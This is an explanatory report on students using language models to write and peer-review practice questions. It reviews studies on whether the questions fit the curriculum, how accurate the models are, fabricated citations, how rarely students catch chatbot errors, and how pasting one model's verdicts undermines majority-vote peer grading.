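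The unlimited group's essays were also more similar to the chatbot's replies than the limited group's (0.552 versus 0.444), but this difference too could easily be due to chance. The limited group received short, general advice, so there was less text for its essays to resemble. Gemini had no memory of earlier messages in the experiment, which confused some students.

Christenson and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that it could detect only very large effects on writing quality. They suggest that limiting access to AI may be better than banning it, and this is worth testing with more students. A larger experiment should also vary the limits separately, because this one changed the number of prompts, the length of replies and the kind of advice all at once.

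## Does the content match what the course teaches?

A question can be original, clear and correct but still wrong for the class. Curriculum alignment is how well content matches a course's topics, learning goals, difficulty, order of teaching, notation and methods. It is narrower than "constructive alignment", a principle of course design from John Biggs (1996). *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (Fan and Liu, 2026) summarises that principle as consistency between what students should learn, what they do to learn it and how teachers assess it.

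Students were using practice material that didn't match their courses before they had language models. American medical students often prepare for licensing exams with commercial question banks, and *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions* notes that these banks often fit a school's own curriculum poorly. A general chatbot has the same weakness because its developers did not build it around any one course. A request for "a question on lists" doesn't specify what the class has covered.

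### A correct question in the wrong week

Suppose a student is in week 4 of an introductory course in Python, a programming language. The class has covered loops, "if" statements and lists, and the goal for the week is to build a new list with a loop. The student asks a model for a multiple-choice question on Python lists and gets this one, which asks what the code prints:

```python
nums = [3, 4, 5, 6]
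print([n * n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0])
```

The correct answer is [16, 36], the squares of the even numbers. The distractors are for students who pick the odd numbers ([9, 25]), forget to square ([4, 6]), or ignore the condition ([9, 16, 25, 36]). A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would approve the question.

But the second line is a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list that this course teaches in week 9. The class would write the same program like this:

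```python
nums = [3, 4, 5, 6]
result = []
for n in nums:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        result.append(n * n)
print(result)
```

A beginner can easily put the line that creates the empty list inside the loop. The program then empties the list on every pass and prints only [36]. Nobody can make that mistake in the one-line version, so a teacher can't use the model's question to find out who would make it.

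| Part of alignment | The course in week 4 | The model's question |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Lists | Lists |
| Learning goal | Build a list with a loop | Read a finished expression |
| Difficulty | Follow familiar code step by step | Decode an unfamiliar line |
| Order of teaching | Loops now, list comprehensions in week 9 | Five weeks early |
| Notation | One step per line | Several steps in one line |
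| Method | Start with an empty list and add to it | List comprehension |

The question covers a topic from the course but uses notation the course doesn't teach, so classmates who get it wrong can't tell whether they misunderstand lists or just don't know the notation. In statistics, notation can mislead students even when they know the method, since some textbooks write p for the population proportion and others write π.

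To notice the mismatch, a student would need to know what the course has covered, what comes later and how the teacher wants the work done. Few students know all this in week 4. An unsure student who sees an unfamiliar line may well assume that they missed a lecture rather than that the model has gone beyond the course.

In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), five students said they had trouble understanding model-written code because it used unfamiliar features. One had only seen Python's "lambda", which defines a small unnamed function, "in passing". When asked about code with list comprehensions, 20 of 33 students at Wellesley College said it was similar to what they would write, compared with 9 of 24 at Oberlin College. The two colleges may teach Python differently, in which case the same code would suit one course better than the other.

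If a student's essay gives a sound account of a theory the course never taught, the teacher who marks it will probably notice. But other beginners are often the first to judge a question in a question bank, and they may not notice that it covers something the course didn't teach.

### Closer to the textbook, harder for the class

*LLMs in the Classroom* (Witsken, Crk and Gultepe, 2025) compared instructor-written and ChatGPT-written questions in a third-year operating systems course with 25 students. The instructor wrote 32 questions for quizzes and exams, then asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for a multiple-choice question on the same topic as each. Each ChatGPT question had to be clear, test the same skill as the instructor's, take similar effort, and have one correct answer and plausible wrong options. If a question didn't meet these criteria, the instructor tried the same prompt in a new conversation.

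Most of ChatGPT's questions failed. One asked how many disk operations it takes to find a file's record, without saying whether the record for the top folder was already in memory. By the instructor's counting method, the answer is six if that record was in memory and seven if it wasn't, but the largest option was five.

Of the 32 questions, 24 had an acceptable counterpart, and each student got one version or the other at random. Students averaged 74% on ChatGPT's questions and 83% on the instructor's. Yet ChatGPT's questions were closer to the course textbook, with an average cosine similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the instructor's.

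Witsken and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training data probably included the textbook, which is from 2014 and easy to find online. The instructor drew on lectures and programming projects as well as the book, and heavily rewrote its end-of-chapter questions. Students who relied on their lecture notes would therefore have been better prepared for the instructor's questions. If this is right, similarity to a textbook is a poor measure of fit with the course as taught.

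ChatGPT's questions may also have been harder, despite the instructor's checks. The instructor's average also seems to include the eight questions that had no ChatGPT counterpart. The researchers collected 459 answers to the instructor's questions and only 255 to ChatGPT's, whereas a random split of 24 pairs would give roughly equal numbers. If the eight unpaired questions were easy, the true gap is smaller than nine points.

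### Relevant to the subject or to the course?

Most comparisons rely on expert ratings. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) combined studies from health education in a network meta-analysis, which can compare several models even when no single study tested them all. On a 10-point scale, experts rated the relevance of ChatGPT 4's questions 0.13 points below that of human-written ones, with a plausible range from 0.44 below to 0.18 above. Questions from Llama 2, an older model from Meta, were rated 0.76 points below.

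The researchers rate the certainty of these results as very low. They found 15 studies, but the relevance comparison uses only two of them, and their search ended in November 2024, so it missed all the current models. The experts were mostly specialists in the medical field concerned, who can judge whether a question matters to their field without knowing what a particular class has learned.

Questions can be relevant to the subject and still be at the wrong level. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, a 2025 comparison for an emergency medicine exam, found that reviewers judged 6% of the AI's questions irrelevant and 14% unsuitable in difficulty, compared with 0% and 1% of the human-written questions. The AI's questions also more often tested remembering and understanding, the lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy.

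Students in their last years are better than beginners at judging whether a question fits the curriculum. In *Can students identify AI?*, a 2026 study, fifth-year medical students at Saarland University in Germany rated questions written by AI and questions from a national exam. In about two-thirds of the ratings, students judged that the question matched the curriculum, with no significant difference between the two sources. This doesn't establish that the sources were equal, because the results are compatible with odds of a match anywhere from 60% lower to nearly three times higher for AI questions.

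### What students leave out of their prompts

In most of these studies, the prompts were written by teachers or researchers, who know what to specify, but students' own prompts matter more for a bank that students fill. In Ibitoye and Popoola's *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 225 computing students answered at least part of a survey between February and April 2026. Asked to describe a case in which an LLM had caused difficulty or confusion, 102 students gave 106 examples. In 31 of these, the LLM's answer was generic or off-target, drifting from the prompt or ignoring the course context. In another five, it was too complex for the task or the student's level.

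These are mentions of bad experiences, so they don't show how often answers don't match the course, and some of the 31 were about answers that were merely vague. The same students seem to know the usual remedy, which is to give the model detailed context. They mentioned this 46 times when asked for their most effective strategy, but mentioned checking its output only 16 times.

Students may not think of what they have been taught as part of the context for a prompt. In Fan and Liu's survey of 234 Chinese students in summer 2026, 70.9% agreed that they include relevant details such as background, scope or intended use. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined actual prompts, which 431 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga wrote in autumn 2025 to help a fictional classmate who was stuck. The students earned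 54–61% of the available marks for describing the problem and the classmate's difficulty, but 3% or less for stating the classmate's level.

Students stated the level much more often immediately after a short lesson in which they studied examples or practised writing such prompts, and some of the gain remained six weeks later. However, these prompts were requests for help, and a student who leaves out the level in them may include it when writing for a question bank.

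There is less direct evidence on practice questions. In *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, 6 of 15 students interviewed had used ChatGPT to make exam-style questions. Lopiano, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say in *Prompting the Question* that students studying alone usually do this without uploading any course material, while researchers have mostly studied questions generated with course material uploaded. They imitated what students do by giving ChatGPT 4.0 short prompts that named only a body system and a style of question.

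Only 23 of the first 300 questions (7.7%) required students to apply or analyse anything. When the researchers asked for challenging or "higher order" questions with detailed patient cases, the share rose to 86 of 210 (41%). The share varied by topic, with 21 of 35 questions on the digestive system reaching the higher level but only 1 of 35 on the urinary system. Asking for higher-order questions therefore didn't guarantee them, at least with this older model. The researchers wrote all 17 prompts themselves and didn't compare the questions with a particular course.

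### Giving the model the course documents

An obvious remedy is to give the model the syllabus, slides and past assignments. The generator in *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) receives a passage of course text, the learning goals for its topic and the permitted levels of Bloom's taxonomy. It is instructed to write only questions strictly relevant to those goals.

The largest test of this approach is *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert et al., 2025), a field study led from Harvard. In spring 2025, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini each class's course description, syllabus and earlier homework or exams, and told it, "Do not infer concepts, only use what is presented in the materials." The same model, in a separate role, then checked each question against the materials, and the rejected questions went back into the prompt as bad examples. A final check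 removed questions that were unsuitable or had a disputed answer, and the hardest ten of those left became the exam.

The process could go wrong by following the course documents too closely. For an advanced biochemistry laboratory course, the model wrote a question about which mistake would get a student's report returned ungraded. The answer was in the documents, but the question had nothing to do with biochemistry, and the judging step rejected it.

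In total, 1,208 students in 71 classes took exams made this way. Another 478 students in 20 statistics classes took human-written questions from a practice paper for Advanced Placement Statistics, a standardised exam for American high-school students. The researchers used item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

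P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, with 0 as the average, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. The AI questions had an average difficulty of −0.45 and an average discrimination of 1.3, compared with 0.35 and 1.2 for the standardised questions. With these averages, the formula gives an average student a 64% chance of answering a typical AI question correctly and a 40% chance for a typical standardised one. The AI questions were easier but separated students about equally well.

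This is good evidence that a model with course documents can write usable exam questions across many subjects. It is weaker evidence that the questions match what the course teaches, because a question on an untaught method can also distinguish stronger students from weaker ones if the stronger ones learned the method elsewhere. The two kinds of exam also covered different subjects, and the researchers did not assign them to classes at random.

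In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, published in November 2026, Roark, Choi and colleagues tested a chatbot built for one course. In the trial, 44 second-year students prepared for one case discussion with a customised version of ChatGPT and for another with notes, textbooks and similar resources. The chatbot followed the learning goals of each case and questioned students about their reasoning. When they used the chatbot, students scored 10.3 out of 12 for written preparation, compared with 9.4 without it, and 14.9 out of 16 for discussion, compared with 13.7. Their scores on two later exam questions per case did not differ significantly.

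The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot's alignment with the course, because the chatbot also made students explain themselves. Separating the two effects would require comparing it with a chatbot that asked the same kind of questions without the course material.

Documents also leave gaps. The topic might appear in the Python syllabus only as "lists", which would not rule out a list comprehension. The slides would show the loop, but a student who uploads the whole term's slides also includes week 9's. The student has to supply the slides up to week 4 and tell the model to use nothing else.

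### Telling the model where students go wrong

Good distractors depend on knowing what a class misunderstands, which slides rarely record. *Tell Me Who Your Students Are* (Shimmei, Uto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AnaQuest that adds this information. Students in a course on human–computer interaction in autumn 2024 answered two open-ended questions a week for eight weeks, giving 50 to 56 answers on each of 16 topics. The researchers gave GPT-4o these answers, the learning goal and five examples, and told it to write false statements that reflected the students' misunderstandings. For comparison, they gave ChatGPT a plain request that named the course and the topic.

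The final exam mixed both sets of questions with eight written by an instructor who had taught the course for more than ten years. Each question asked which of three statements were correct. The instructor chose which of the models' statements to use, so the 57 students who took the exam never saw the worst ones.

Plain ChatGPT's false statements were too obviously false, and mostly only the weakest students believed them. AnaQuest's performed more like the instructor's, with a measured distance of 13.7 from them, compared with 36.6 for ChatGPT's. Three other instructors of the course rated all three sets of questions about equally, including on their fit with the learning goal. Expert ratings can therefore miss a difference that appears when students answer, which is another reason for caution about the relevance scores in the meta-analysis.

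AnaQuest's advantage could be explained by the small number of questions, or by its having the learning goal, the examples or the students' answers. A student writing for a question bank also doesn't have fifty classmates' answers. The student can get one real misunderstanding by asking a lab partner, as Ben did for his question about red blood cells, but has to recognise that it is a misunderstanding.

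### Tagging questions and checking coverage

A teacher can ask students to tag each question with a learning goal, such as "build a list with a loop". The author and reviewers can then compare the question with that goal. If the platform recorded only topics, a list comprehension would pass under "lists". A teacher could also ask students to cite the lecture or slide that taught the method. A student who can't find a list comprehension in the slides so far has found the mismatch without having mastered the course.

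Tags work only if someone checks them, since a student can paste the list of goals into a model and have it choose one. Assigning topics in advance has a similar limit. According to *Development of a Universal Prompt as a Scalable Generative AI-Assisted Tool*, groups of students at Geisinger Commonwealth School of Medicine in Pennsylvania write questions on assigned topics, but they share the questions without faculty review, and the quality is inconsistent.

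Teachers can also compare the whole question bank with the curriculum. *Coverage of course topics in a student generated MCQ repository* (2009) did this for a PeerWise bank from an introductory programming course, using a list of typical topics. Students could write about anything, but together they covered every major topic. The study predates LLMs, and its result may not hold if many students now give a model the same short request.

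In a hypothetical Python class, students have written 120 questions for eight learning goals. The teacher counts the questions by tag, finds that two goals have none, and assigns those goals next. The teacher also finds 12 questions tagged for building a list with a loop. If ten of those use list comprehensions instead, only two give practice in what the class is learning, and the teacher would have to open the questions to find out.

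## How accurate is the content, and do students catch the errors?

A question can fit the course and still have the wrong option marked as correct. The harm depends on how often models make such mistakes and how often students notice them. Researchers have to measure the two separately, because even a model that is rarely wrong can mislead a student who never checks its answers.

### Kinds of error

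A hallucination is false or invented material that a model states as fact. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) lists made-up citations, false dates, invented statistics, wrong explanations and faulty code. Such an error does the most damage in the answer key of a shared question bank, because classmates use the key to check their understanding.

People also write wrong answer keys. Before scoring several models on statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examined every multiple-choice question on which no more than one model agreed with the official answer. It found wrong keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school exam. One key confused a simple random sample with a stratified sample, in which researchers draw separately from each subgroup. Teachers could check a student question bank this way, though the method misses any wrong key that most models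 agree with.

An explanation can also be true but incomplete for the course. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined comments that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in Munich. Students there had learned two ways to calculate chi-squared, which measures how far a table of counts departs from what would be expected if two variables were unrelated. In 14 comments, GPT-4 printed the short formula but explained the steps of the long one. Both methods are valid, but a first-year student will not be able to match the steps to the formula. Unlike a question on untaught material, this kind of error can occur even when the topic is right.

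### Invented references

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) sorts bad references by how hard they are to detect. References to papers that do not exist are the easiest to catch. References that mix real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors, are harder. Correct citations of real papers that do not support the student's claim are the hardest.

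Recognising an author's name in a reference is not much help in judging whether the source exists. At the University of Mississippi, Watson (2025) found in *Hallucinated Citation Analysis* that most of the invented sources in students' work mixed real authors, titles and publications. Academics also cite such sources. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a computing-education paper that cited a work its listed authors had never written, though all of them were prominent in the field.

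Language models often invent references when asked for them, but far fewer invented references appear in finished papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Its own audit of several models found rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, and newer models were not always better. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of LLM research were invented, then corrected the figure to about 0.14% because the original method had misread and misclassified citations. In *Testing Our Foundations*, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references. However, confirmed cases at SIGCSE, a large computing-education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

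Models can also help find invented references. Ali and Elawady took 100 references from student dissertations and altered 20 of them, replacing ten with papers that did not exist and giving ten false details. When the researchers asked the models to search scholarly databases, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged nine and missed one whose title was close to that of a real paper. The models caught only some of the false details, and the researchers did not count how many of the 80 genuine references the models wrongly flagged. A teacher should therefore look up a flagged reference before concluding that the student or a model made it up.

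### How accurate are current models?

Older error rates are now mostly out of date. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, described a 2024 study in which two Berkeley researchers cut ChatGPT's errors in algebra help to nearly zero but could not get them below 13% in statistics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that tutors in a British classroom trial found factual errors in only five of 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3. The two studies covered different subjects and tasks, however, and many tutoring messages simply ask the pupil to explain a step, which leaves little room for factual error.

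Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* by giving different models the same 70 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote for a German course on visual data analysis. Each question had four options, any number of which could be correct, and a model had to judge all four correctly. Averaged over 12 prompt wordings, GPT-4o got 61% of the questions fully right and GPT-5.2 got 71%. Adding the course slides raised GPT-5.2's score from 50–66% to 81–87%. Some of its errors without the slides may have been answers that another course would accept.

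Models released since then do better, but they still fail unpredictably on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try.

The questions came in sets of four close variants, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. The top five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because wrong answers cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every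 time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking a model again can therefore expose some of its errors but not all.

Checking a few answers is also a poor test of the rest. When one of the 12 best models failed on a set of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A student who has a model write four versions of a question and checks three of them may still miss the bad one.

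About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, so a question about a circuit diagram or graph needs more checking than one in plain text. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question. This could easily happen when a student alters a textbook problem to make a new one.

Models would probably fail less often on a typical set of practice questions than these results suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People also make mistakes on these questions. Without a calculator or the internet, they averaged 91% on the original question in each set, even after the researchers had removed the ones that people found hardest.

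### Do students notice?

The most worrying result comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested an introductory statistics chatbot programmed to make a specific factual error on the topic being studied. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They also had an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem using a button under each reply, and could earn a small bonus for doing so.

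Participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li works. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed participants' learning and their confidence in their own ability.

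The practice scores partly measure how often people used a false answer, which is not the same as lasting harm to their knowledge. Some participants may also have noticed an error without reporting it. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. In interviews and surveys, some participants said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does not protect beginners. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found a similar pattern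 in information searches. When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to reach the right answer if they trusted it less or knew more about chatbots.

People still learned when given false feedback in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a 2025 trial by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues. They randomly assigned 252 learners to receive accurate LLM feedback, feedback that was wrong half the time, feedback that was always wrong, or no feedback on 12 maths problems. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson. Those given accurate feedback and those given feedback that was always wrong both improved more than those given none.

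Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, which made them think harder. These learners spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback, and learners who received more false feedback rated it as less accurate. However, the group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. Their feedback was closer to what students get from a real chatbot, which is right often enough that students trust it somewhat. The test also repeated the same questions, so it does not show whether people could solve new ones.

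Stamatakis and colleagues randomly divided volunteers from two master's courses into three groups, and each group took the same test twice on material the students had already covered. One group never saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations, one saw them only on the first attempt and one only on the second. Some of GPT-4o's answers were wrong.

| Course | GPT-4o's score | First attempt without output (two groups) | First attempt with output |
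|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis (36 students) | 90% | 79% and 81% | 85% |
| Computer vision (34 students) | 84% | 91% and 95% | 86% |

In both courses, students who saw GPT-4o's output scored closer to GPT-4o, which raised their scores where it did better than they did and lowered them where it did worse. The main statistical tests found no significant effect, but with 9 to 16 students in each group, the study could detect only large effects. In the data analysis course, students who saw the output on the first attempt agreed with 88% of GPT-4o's answers, compared with 65% among those who never saw it. These figures include GPT-4o's correct answers, so they don't show how many of its errors students accepted.

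Engineering students at Duke University did much better at judging solutions. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 of them four short physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of which were wrong. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (8%) but rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21%). Students made more mistakes if they used AI more often, though differences in ability or interest may explain this, rather than AI use itself.

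In the Munich audit, 70 students took the mock exam in January 2024, and GPT-4 commented on their answers with access to the teacher's solutions. Of its 2,389 comments, 167 (7%) contained an error, under a broad definition that included single wrong words. Errors appeared in 11% of the comments on wrong answers but only 3% of those on correct ones, so students were more likely to get a faulty explanation when they most needed one. The audit did not measure whether students noticed the errors.

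Some errors were easy to spot. GPT-4 told ten students that their answer of 0.3021 euros was wrong and that the correct answer was 30 cents. Other errors were "silent", as Herklotz and colleagues call them. In one regression question, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, but in 30 comments GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A student who had misunderstood the variable would find nothing odd in that explanation. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of the students who had taken the mock exam rated the comments useful. This rating is weak evidence of accuracy, because most comments were correct and students may not have noticed the errors in the others.

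### Why detection varies so much

Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference between these studies. The Duke students had taken or were taking a course in the subject, while many of Li's participants were learning statistics as they went. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes an example where knowing something beforehand helped. ChatGPT told a student that the mean of a set of scores was 11. The student asked whether it was actually 12.167, and ChatGPT corrected itself. Without another figure to compare with ChatGPT's, the student would have had no reason to object.

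Whether students catch errors also depends on the task. The Duke survey asked students to judge whether each solution was correct, so they were looking for mistakes, and half the solutions were wrong. Li's participants were trying to solve problems, and every check took time away from that. A student writing a question for a class bank is in a similar position to Li's participants, especially if the course gives credit for submitting the question but not for checking it.

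The kind of error also affects detection. People have more chances to become suspicious of feedback that is wrong every time than of a single false step in a fluent explanation. As models improve, more of their errors will probably be isolated like this. The experiments therefore do not support a general detection rate for students, and Li's 15% is best read as a warning about beginners using a chatbot they have little reason to doubt.

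Li suggests that teachers may want to wait until students know the basics before giving them a chatbot. The suggestion follows from the finding about prior knowledge, but the experiment did not test delaying access.

### Chatbots that make errors easier to notice

A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot's replies. Shorter replies helped learners notice faulty logic, perhaps because a long explanation can hide a bad step. But these learners were no more likely to consult other sources, so shorter replies would do little to help them catch a false fact that contains no visible contradiction.

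The other version expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that always sounds unsure doesn't show learners which replies to doubt, so they may ignore correct help as well. Li and colleagues recommend making the uncertainty signal more credible and keeping learners engaged in the work when they stop using the chatbot. The signal would be more useful if it appeared mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, but this requires a model that can estimate its own errors.

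General warnings have a similar weakness. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) describes a classroom experiment with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were learning to solve pairs of equations. A cartoon fox gave them hints. Some students saw a warning that the fox could make mistakes, while the rest saw only a request to read its messages carefully.

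Students who saw the warning asked for more hints than those who didn't (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but they made about as many errors and took about as long. The fox's hints were all correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have helped students catch a false one. It is odd that a warning about the fox led students to ask it for more help. They may have wanted to check its earlier hints, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves.

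### One wrong key in a shared question bank

Suppose a physics student submits this question: "A ball is thrown straight up. What is its acceleration at the highest point?" The student marks "zero" as the correct answer and adds a language model's explanation that the ball is not moving at that moment. The acceleration is actually about 10 m/s² downwards, because gravity acts on the ball throughout. If the acceleration were zero, the ball would stay where it was.

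The number of classmates who see the wrong key before someone reports it depends on how likely each one is to report it. If each classmate independently reports it with probability p, the chance that n in a row say nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A realistic n is about 20, the average number of answers per question in Denny's *PeerWise*, which reports that 570 engineering students at Auckland wrote 1,700 questions in six weeks of 2007 and answered them 35,000 times. In the table, the 15% comes from Li's experiment and the other two chances are invented.

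| Chance that each student reports the error | Students who see it before the first report, on average | Chance that none of 20 students reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | almost zero |
| 15% | 5.4 | 4% |
| 5% | 12.2 | 36% |

If each student has a 15% chance of catching an error, someone will probably catch it, but by then about five classmates will have seen the wrong key. They may never see the correction unless the platform sends it to them. A good peer review before release would prevent this. *Quality of Student Contributed Questions Using PeerWise* (Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Simon, 2009) also found, before LLMs existed, that students catch errors. Classmates had detected and corrected every error in the few faulty questions it examined.

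The calculation is optimistic for this question, because the wrong answer is a common misconception. Students who share it will choose "zero", be marked correct and see nothing to report. PeerWise would not help, because it alerts students only when most of the class disagrees with the author. Checking the key with the same model might not help either. When Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 20 mechanics questions 100 times each, it gave the same wrong answer every time on two of them. They gave it screenshots and allowed only a one-letter reply, and newer models do better, but a repeated answer is still weak evidence that a key is correct.

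By the same arithmetic, a more accurate bank can mislead more students. Suppose 5% of the 1,700 keys are wrong, about the share of physics students' questions that Bates and colleagues found to be wrong or seriously flawed before LLMs. If students have a 15% chance of reporting a wrong key when they see one, they would see those 85 wrong keys about 460 times before the first reports. Now suppose that better models cut the number to 51, but students trust the bank more and their chance of reporting an error drops to 5%. They would see wrong keys about 620 times. At that lower reporting rate, the number of wrong keys would have to fall below about 38 for students to see them less often than before.

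## What happens when students use a model to review or grade each other's work?

A good peer review catches a wrong answer key before classmates study from it. Writing the review should also teach the reviewer something. A student who has a model write it may still help catch the error but probably learns less. When several reviewers rely on the same model, the class is also less protected against errors.

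### What the reviewer is meant to learn

The main skill is judging the quality of one's own or a classmate's work, which Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, calls evaluative judgement. For example, the key to the question about the ball thrown straight up gives its acceleration at the highest point as zero. A careful reviewer solves the problem before looking at the key, gets 10 m/s² downwards and then has to decide which answer is wrong. To reject the question, the reviewer must explain how a ball can be still for an instant and yet be accelerating. Khosravi and colleagues point out that students have one advantage over experts here, because they can judge a question by the misconceptions they once had.

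If a model writes a student's peer review, the author may receive a good explanation, but the reviewer has done none of the work. The platform gives that reviewer the same credit as one who wrote the review themselves.

There is some evidence that students benefit more from giving feedback than from getting it. *Enhancing Peer Feedback Practices with Generative AI* (Greisel, Hornstein and colleagues, 2025) includes four studies, one of which builds on an analysis of 243 courses that each had several peer-review assignments. The length of the comments students wrote was the strongest predictor of how much they improved by the next assignment, while the length of the comments they received did not predict improvement on average. The link may only reflect that keen students write more, and it varied a great deal between assignments. If students start pasting in a model's comments, length will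 stop being a sign of effort.

In another of the four studies, 50 graduate students at a Dutch university reported how they had used AI for an essay and the peer reviews that went with it. Their teachers had shown them prompts for both. Of these students, 72% had used AI for some part of the work, more for giving feedback than for acting on it. Those who used it while reviewing made more suggestions about structure and argument and gave less praise on small points to soften their criticism. Their classmates may have benefited, but the study did not test whether the reviewers became better at judging work.

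### How platforms combine reviews

Even good reviewers make mistakes, so platforms such as RiPPLE ask several students to review each question. A teacher cannot settle thousands of mixed verdicts, and the software has to combine them. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If five reviewers each have an 80% chance of giving the right verdict, and they make their mistakes independently, the chances are:

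- All five are right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205

If five reviewers each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the principle in 1785. When each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority does worse than a single reviewer. If a misconception is so common that each reviewer has only a 40% chance of spotting it, a majority of five spots it only 32% of the time.

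A majority vote also gives careful and careless reviewers equal weight. Khosravi and colleagues describe software that estimates how reliable each reviewer is and gives the reliable ones more weight. For independent reviewers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A reviewer who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, while four who are right 60% of the time get 0.4 each, or 1.6 together. The strong reviewer therefore outvotes the other four, and the weighted verdict is right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a simple majority of the same five people.

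The platform doesn't know these probabilities in advance, but it can estimate them from how often a reviewer agrees with the others, or from the reviewer's answers to questions whose correct verdict the teacher already knows. In 2005, Hamer, Ma and Kwong published a method for detecting "rogue" reviewers, who seem to assign scores arbitrarily, and giving their scores less weight.

### Five reviews from one model

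All this assumes that reviewers make their mistakes separately. If five students paste in the verdict of one model that is right 90% of the time, the platform has recorded one opinion five times, and the majority is right 90% of the time. Each review is more accurate than a student's own would have been, yet the combined verdict is less accurate. The table shows what happens as more of the five reviewers switch to the model:

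| Reviewers who paste the model's verdict | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| One | 95.7% |
| Two | 94.4% |
| Three, four or five | 90.0% |

When five students grade by majority vote, it helps if one of them uses the model, because the model adds a good independent opinion. Once three use it, their votes decide every question, regardless of what the other two think.

When students use the same model, the class also loses disagreement as a sign that a verdict may be wrong. Over 1,000 questions, five independent reviewers would reach about 58 wrong verdicts, about 51 of them by a 3–2 vote. A teacher who checked all 256 verdicts decided 3–2 would correct most of the errors. Five students using the same model would reach 100 wrong verdicts, all unanimous.

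Weighting reviewers' grades by reliability can make this worse. Students who paste in the same verdict will agree, so software that judges reliability by agreement will rate them highly. A student who solves the problem and correctly disagrees will look unreliable.

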